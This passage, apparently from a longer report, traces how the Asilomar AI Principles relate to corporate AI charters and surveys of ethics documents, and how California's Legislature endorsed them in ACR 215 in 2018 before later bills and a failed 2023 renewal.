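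OpenAI's charter of April 2018 is the corporate text closest to the Longer-term Issues. In it, the company promises to use its influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. The second promise goes further than principle 5, which calls only for teams to cooperate. The charter does not mention the Asilomar AI Principles, and OpenAI had little need to draw on them, since its founders had already said in 2015 that they wanted AI to benefit humanity as a whole.

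Google's AI principles, published in June 2018, do not mention the Asilomar principles. They commit the company to safety, privacy, accountability and avoiding unfair bias, and rule out work on weapons. Asilomar Principle 18 is also about weapons, but Google had a more immediate reason to address the subject. Thousands of its employees had just protested against its work on a US military drone project.

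Sony's 2018 guidelines are also among the ten corporate documents that Zeng and colleagues examined. The companies wrote more about collaboration than academic bodies and governments did, and less about privacy and security. Zeng and colleagues suspected that companies avoid the latter two subjects because they are sensitive for them. If so, companies were choosing themes to suit their own position, which makes it harder to identify a common source for their texts.

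### What surveys of ethics documents can show

By 2020 there were enough AI ethics documents to support a small research field. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reports 117 published between 2015 and 2020. Research and professional organisations were among the first to publish, and private companies eventually published the most. In the best-known survey, from 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues found 84 documents and read them for recurring values, as *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) describes. Companies issued 22.6% of the documents and government agencies 21.4%. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for about 40%, and Japan for 4.8%.

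Jobin and colleagues identified eleven values: transparency, justice, non-maleficence, responsibility, privacy, beneficence, freedom, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity. Superintelligence is not among them, and they would presumably have counted any passage on catastrophic risk under non-maleficence, as AI4People did. A survey of this kind shows well what most documents have in common but tends to obscure what only a few contain.

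Surveys also treat documents as separate when some of them draw on others. The comparison table in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) has one column for Asilomar and another for AI4People, even though more than a third of the principles that AI4People merged came from Asilomar. A simple count includes a theme twice if it appears in both columns, so frequencies exaggerate independent agreement. They also cannot show which documents drew on which.

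Of these surveys, the one by Zeng and colleagues is the most useful for the long-term themes, because they searched for these themes by name. They chose keywords for ten topics, one of which was AGI and superintelligence, and used a language model trained on news text to add words with similar meanings. They counted a document as covering a topic if any of the words appeared in it even once. Even by this generous test, most of the 27 sets of principles did not cover AGI and superintelligence. A later author could have picked up a concern about privacy or safety from dozens of sources, but only a few lists dealt with superintelligence in 2018. A later document that deals with it is therefore a much better place to look for Asilomar's influence, which is why the Beijing clause deserves more attention than the many resemblances on privacy.

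## California's 2018 resolution and what followed from it

In 2018, California's legislators adopted Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 (ACR 215), which reprints all 23 Asilomar AI Principles and declares support for them. The resolution expresses the Legislature's position but is not binding law. The next year, Kevin Kiley, the Assembly member who introduced it, tried to build on it with a bill about the state's own use of AI, but the bill seems to have failed. In 2023 another member tried to renew the endorsement, but the Senate let the measure lapse.

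### From introduction to adoption

Kiley, a Republican first elected in 2016, was vice-chair of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. On 6 March 2018 the committee held a joint hearing on AI, with the agenda set out in its *Identifying the promises and challenges of artificial intelligence* (2018). Kiley introduced ACR 215 a month later. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had published the principles, reported that it had worked with him to develop the measure endorsing them.

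In *Kiley*, an article for the trade news site Techwire, Nick-Kearney quotes Kiley's reasons for the resolution. Kiley expected AI to "shake the foundations of just about every policy area", and thought the Legislature had so far considered it only narrowly. He pointed to principle 3, on exchange between AI researchers and policy-makers, and said he was using the resolution to begin that dialogue and put the issues "on people's radar". He also mentioned that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles.

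The main steps, from LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018), were:

| Date in 2018 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April | Kiley introduced the resolution | None |
| 19 June | Assembly privacy committee approved it | 10–0 |
| 25 June | Assembly adopted it | No count listed |
| 14 August | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it | 5–0, two not voting |
| 30 August | Senate adopted it | 39–0, one not voting |
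| 7 September | Legislature filed it with the Secretary of State | None |

Seven Democrats and three Republicans voted in the 10–0 vote, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2018). The count for 25 June is missing, but Assembly staff later wrote that nobody in either house had voted no.

Of the Assembly's 80 members, 73 sponsored the resolution, including Kiley. They were 51 Democrats and 22 Republicans. LegiScan counts 52 Democrats, 20 Republicans and one independent because it uses later party labels for Brian Maienschein and Chad Mayes, who were both still Republicans in 2018. The Assembly revised the list of co-authors on the day it voted, and some members may have added their names only then. Republican John Moorlach presented the measure in the Senate.

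CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018), an entry in a news organisation's database of California bills, lists about an hour of discussion across four hearings: 31 minutes in the Senate Judiciary Committee, 20 in another committee, 6 on the Assembly floor and 5 on the Senate floor. These times may include discussion of other measures. They do not show what anyone argued, so Kiley's interviews remain the best guide to the case for the resolution.

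### What the Legislature agreed to

The California Legislature's resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), opens with "whereas" clauses stating that AI is improving quickly, will disrupt fields such as healthcare, law and education, and could greatly benefit people if developers make it secure, reliable and consistent with human values. The principles follow in full. The Legislature then "expresses its support" for them as "guiding values" for developing AI and for making public policy about it.

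The resolution requires action only from the Chief Clerk of the Assembly, who must send copies of it to its author. It creates no agency and provides no money, and legislators do not have to check later bills against the principles. Supporting it therefore committed them to very little, which probably explains the unanimous votes better than any deep agreement about AI would. Some of the principles, such as number 18 on avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons, also lie largely outside a state's powers.

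The Legislature kept all the principles under "Longer-term Issues." Japanese officials and the AI4People group had each dropped or diluted several of these principles when they sorted the list under their own headings. California's legislators reprinted the list without sorting it, so they formally supported strict controls on self-improving AI and the principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. It is unclear whether many of them had thought about those two principles.

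The resolution does not name FLI. It attributes the principles to AI researchers, economists, legal scholars, ethicists and philosophers who met at Asilomar, and leaves out the technology executives and donors who also attended. A legislator who read only the resolution would have thought the principles were the work of independent scholars. The omission is significant for critics such as Blue and Hogan, who think the industry had too much say at the conference.

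Not all of FLI's descriptions of the result were accurate. Its annual report for 2018 calls ACR 215 a "new law". The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), an announcement from the day after the Senate vote, describes the measure as "legislation" that the State of California adopted. "State of California" is too broad, because only the Legislature had acted and a concurrent resolution does not need the governor's signature. But the announcement also says that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations" and calls the vote a historic show of support, which is fair apart from "historic". In one place, the annual report understates the support by attributing it to 39 California representatives, which counts only the senators even though the Assembly had also adopted the resolution.

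Kiley and FLI also wanted somewhat different things from the resolution. In the announcement, Kiley hoped the endorsement would help reinforce "California's competitive edge" in AI while spreading the benefits widely. Jessica Cussins, who led FLI's AI policy work, wanted new norms to counteract "dangerous race dynamics". The two aims are compatible if California competes by being trusted, but a legislator could support the resolution as good for local business without thinking much about principle 5, on avoiding races that compromise safety.

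### Two bills in 2019

Kiley won re-election in November 2018. In Techwire's article *Kiley*, published after the vote, he said the Legislature would look at how to build on ACR 215. He named Moorlach and the Democrats Bill Monning and Hannah-Beth Jackson as receptive senators. He thought the timing was good because the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight body, had just published a report on AI that mentioned his resolution.

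The Little Hoover Commission's report had more effect on the next bill than the resolution did. Assembly Bill 976 (AB 976), by the Democrat Ed Chau, would have set up an advisory commission on AI in state government services. *AB 976* (2019), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, traces the idea to the seventh of the Little Hoover Commission's nine recommendations. The advisory commission's eight unpaid members, four of them chosen by the governor, would have gathered public views on how AI could improve state services, planned pilot projects and reported by 1 November 2020. Any recommendation would have needed further legislation to take effect.

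FLI wrote in support of AB 976. It approved of the inclusion of outside experts and the plan to start with closely monitored pilots. It also suggested that the commission, or one like it, could develop minimum standards for the state's use of AI, covering accountability, safety and security, privacy, and monitoring for effects such as job losses and discrimination.

Kiley's Assembly Bill 459 (AB 459), as amended on 25 March 2019, would have given the commission that task. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the same four subjects in the same order in *AB 459* (2019). After describing FLI's proposal, they wrote, "That is precisely what this bill does." Kiley presented the bill as building on ACR 215, which he called "only the first step".

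The bill overlaps only partly with the principles:

| Subject of the proposed standards | Nearest Asilomar principle |
|---|---|
| Human responsibility for AI tools | 9, on the responsibility of designers and builders |
| Appeals against decisions made by AI tools | None |
| Transparency and explainability | 7 and 8, on explaining harm and court decisions |
| Reliability, robustness and preventing misuse | 2, 6 and 9 |
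| Privacy | 12 and 13 |
| Automation and job losses | 2, as a research question, and 15, on shared prosperity |
| Bias and discrimination | None |

Nothing in AB 459 concerns superintelligence or catastrophe. That is reasonable for a bill about government services, but it means the most distinctive part of the Asilomar text had no effect on the only bill whose author linked it to the resolution. The bill's appeals provision would have given residents real protection. Its 25 March version covered only decisions "to use" AI tools, but Kiley accepted a correction changing this to decisions "made by" them, so that a person refused a benefit by an AI tool could challenge the refusal itself.

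FLI's letter explains the content of AB 459 much better than the principles do. The letter and the bill both mention bias and discrimination, which the 23 principles do not. The resolution may still have helped by giving Kiley an interest in the subject and a working relationship with FLI. If so, the influence came more through people who already knew each other than through the text the Legislature had endorsed.

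AB 459 could take effect only if AB 976 became law and was in force by 1 January 2020. Even then, the commission would have only recommended standards to the Legislature. AB 976 passed the privacy committee and went to the Accountability and Administrative Review Committee, which was also due to hear AB 459 if it advanced. FLI had written to support AB 976, but the staff analysis of AB 459 lists no registered supporters or opponents.

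Neither bill appears to have become law. When Assembly staff summarised AI proposals in July 2023, they described new bills to create an Office of Artificial Intelligence, an AI working group and an inventory of high-risk systems in state agencies. They did not mention an existing commission or minimum standards, as they very probably would have if the 2019 bills had passed.

Four other AI bills were before the Legislature in spring 2019, on subjects such as a chief AI officer and a plan for using AI in state services. Almost everyone in the Assembly had co-sponsored ACR 215, including two of these bills' authors, Rudy Salas and Ian Calderon. The staff summaries do not connect any of these bills to the principles.

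### The attempt to repeat the endorsement

In June 2023 Assembly member Josh Hoover introduced ACR 96, which was almost a copy of ACR 215. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023) describes it as expressing "continued support", but the resolution does not mention the Legislature's earlier endorsement of the principles. The main change was to the number of signatories, which Hoover's text gives as 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 "leaders in government, industry, and academia". These add up to 5,720, the total on FLI's current page. The "leaders" were therefore all the signatories not counted as researchers, and any visitor to the page could sign.

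The committee's analysis shows that people could recommend the principles while reading them loosely. Staff wrote that the measure did not specifically address the existential threat raised in a recent statement by AI company heads and researchers, although they had just reprinted principle 21, which refers to existential risks. They also wrote that the principles were meant to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits. The principles call for sharing AI's benefits and prosperity widely, but do not mention profits.

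Two databases record different outcomes for ACR 96. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a collection of AI laws and policies, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) lists its status as "Failed". The Assembly adopted it 74–0 on 14 August 2023, and nine days later the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee, the last step CalMatters lists.

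CalMatters is right. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) for 30 November 2024 prints a message in which the Senate returns ACR 96 "without further action". The Senate never adopted it, and a concurrent resolution needs both houses. AGORA's enactment date is the day of that message, so a person or program probably mistook the end of the measure's history for its adoption. This does not affect the validity of the 2018 endorsement.

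The Legislature did complete a different AI resolution that summer. Open States' *SCR 17* (2023) records that SCR 17 passed the Assembly on the same day as ACR 96 and was final by 23 August, the day ACR 96 reached the Senate Judiciary Committee. SCR 17 supports the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose five principles include protection against algorithmic discrimination, according to Government Technology. It also goes further than ACR 215 by committing the Legislature to examining and implementing those principles in its own laws and policies. The Senate may have thought one statement of AI principles was enough, but the timing alone does not prove it.

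A third resolution from 2023, AJR 6, used an Asilomar principle to argue that the US government should impose a moratorium of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Its preamble cites the "widely endorsed" principles and repeats principle 20, on planning for advanced AI with suitable care and resources (CalMatters, 2023). The argument closely follows FLI's open letter of March 2023, which called for the same pause. The Assembly's privacy committee never acted on the resolution.

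### Other governments

In its 2018 announcement, FLI encouraged other governmental bodies to support the principles. There is no sign that any did by the end of 2019. FLI's annual report for 2018, which Tegmark introduced in February 2019, names only California, and FLI had good reason to publicise a second endorsement. The report was too early to cover any endorsement later in 2019. The Assembly's analysis of ACR 96 mentions no other endorsement either, although another legislature's support would have been a useful argument for renewing California's.

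The European Parliament's 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons referred, by FLI's account, to FLI's pledge against lethal autonomous weapons and its earlier open letters on the subject. Principle 18 also opposes an arms race in such weapons. FLI lists the resolution alongside ACR 215 under the heading "Legislative Resolutions", but supporting a ban on these weapons is not the same as endorsing the Asilomar list.
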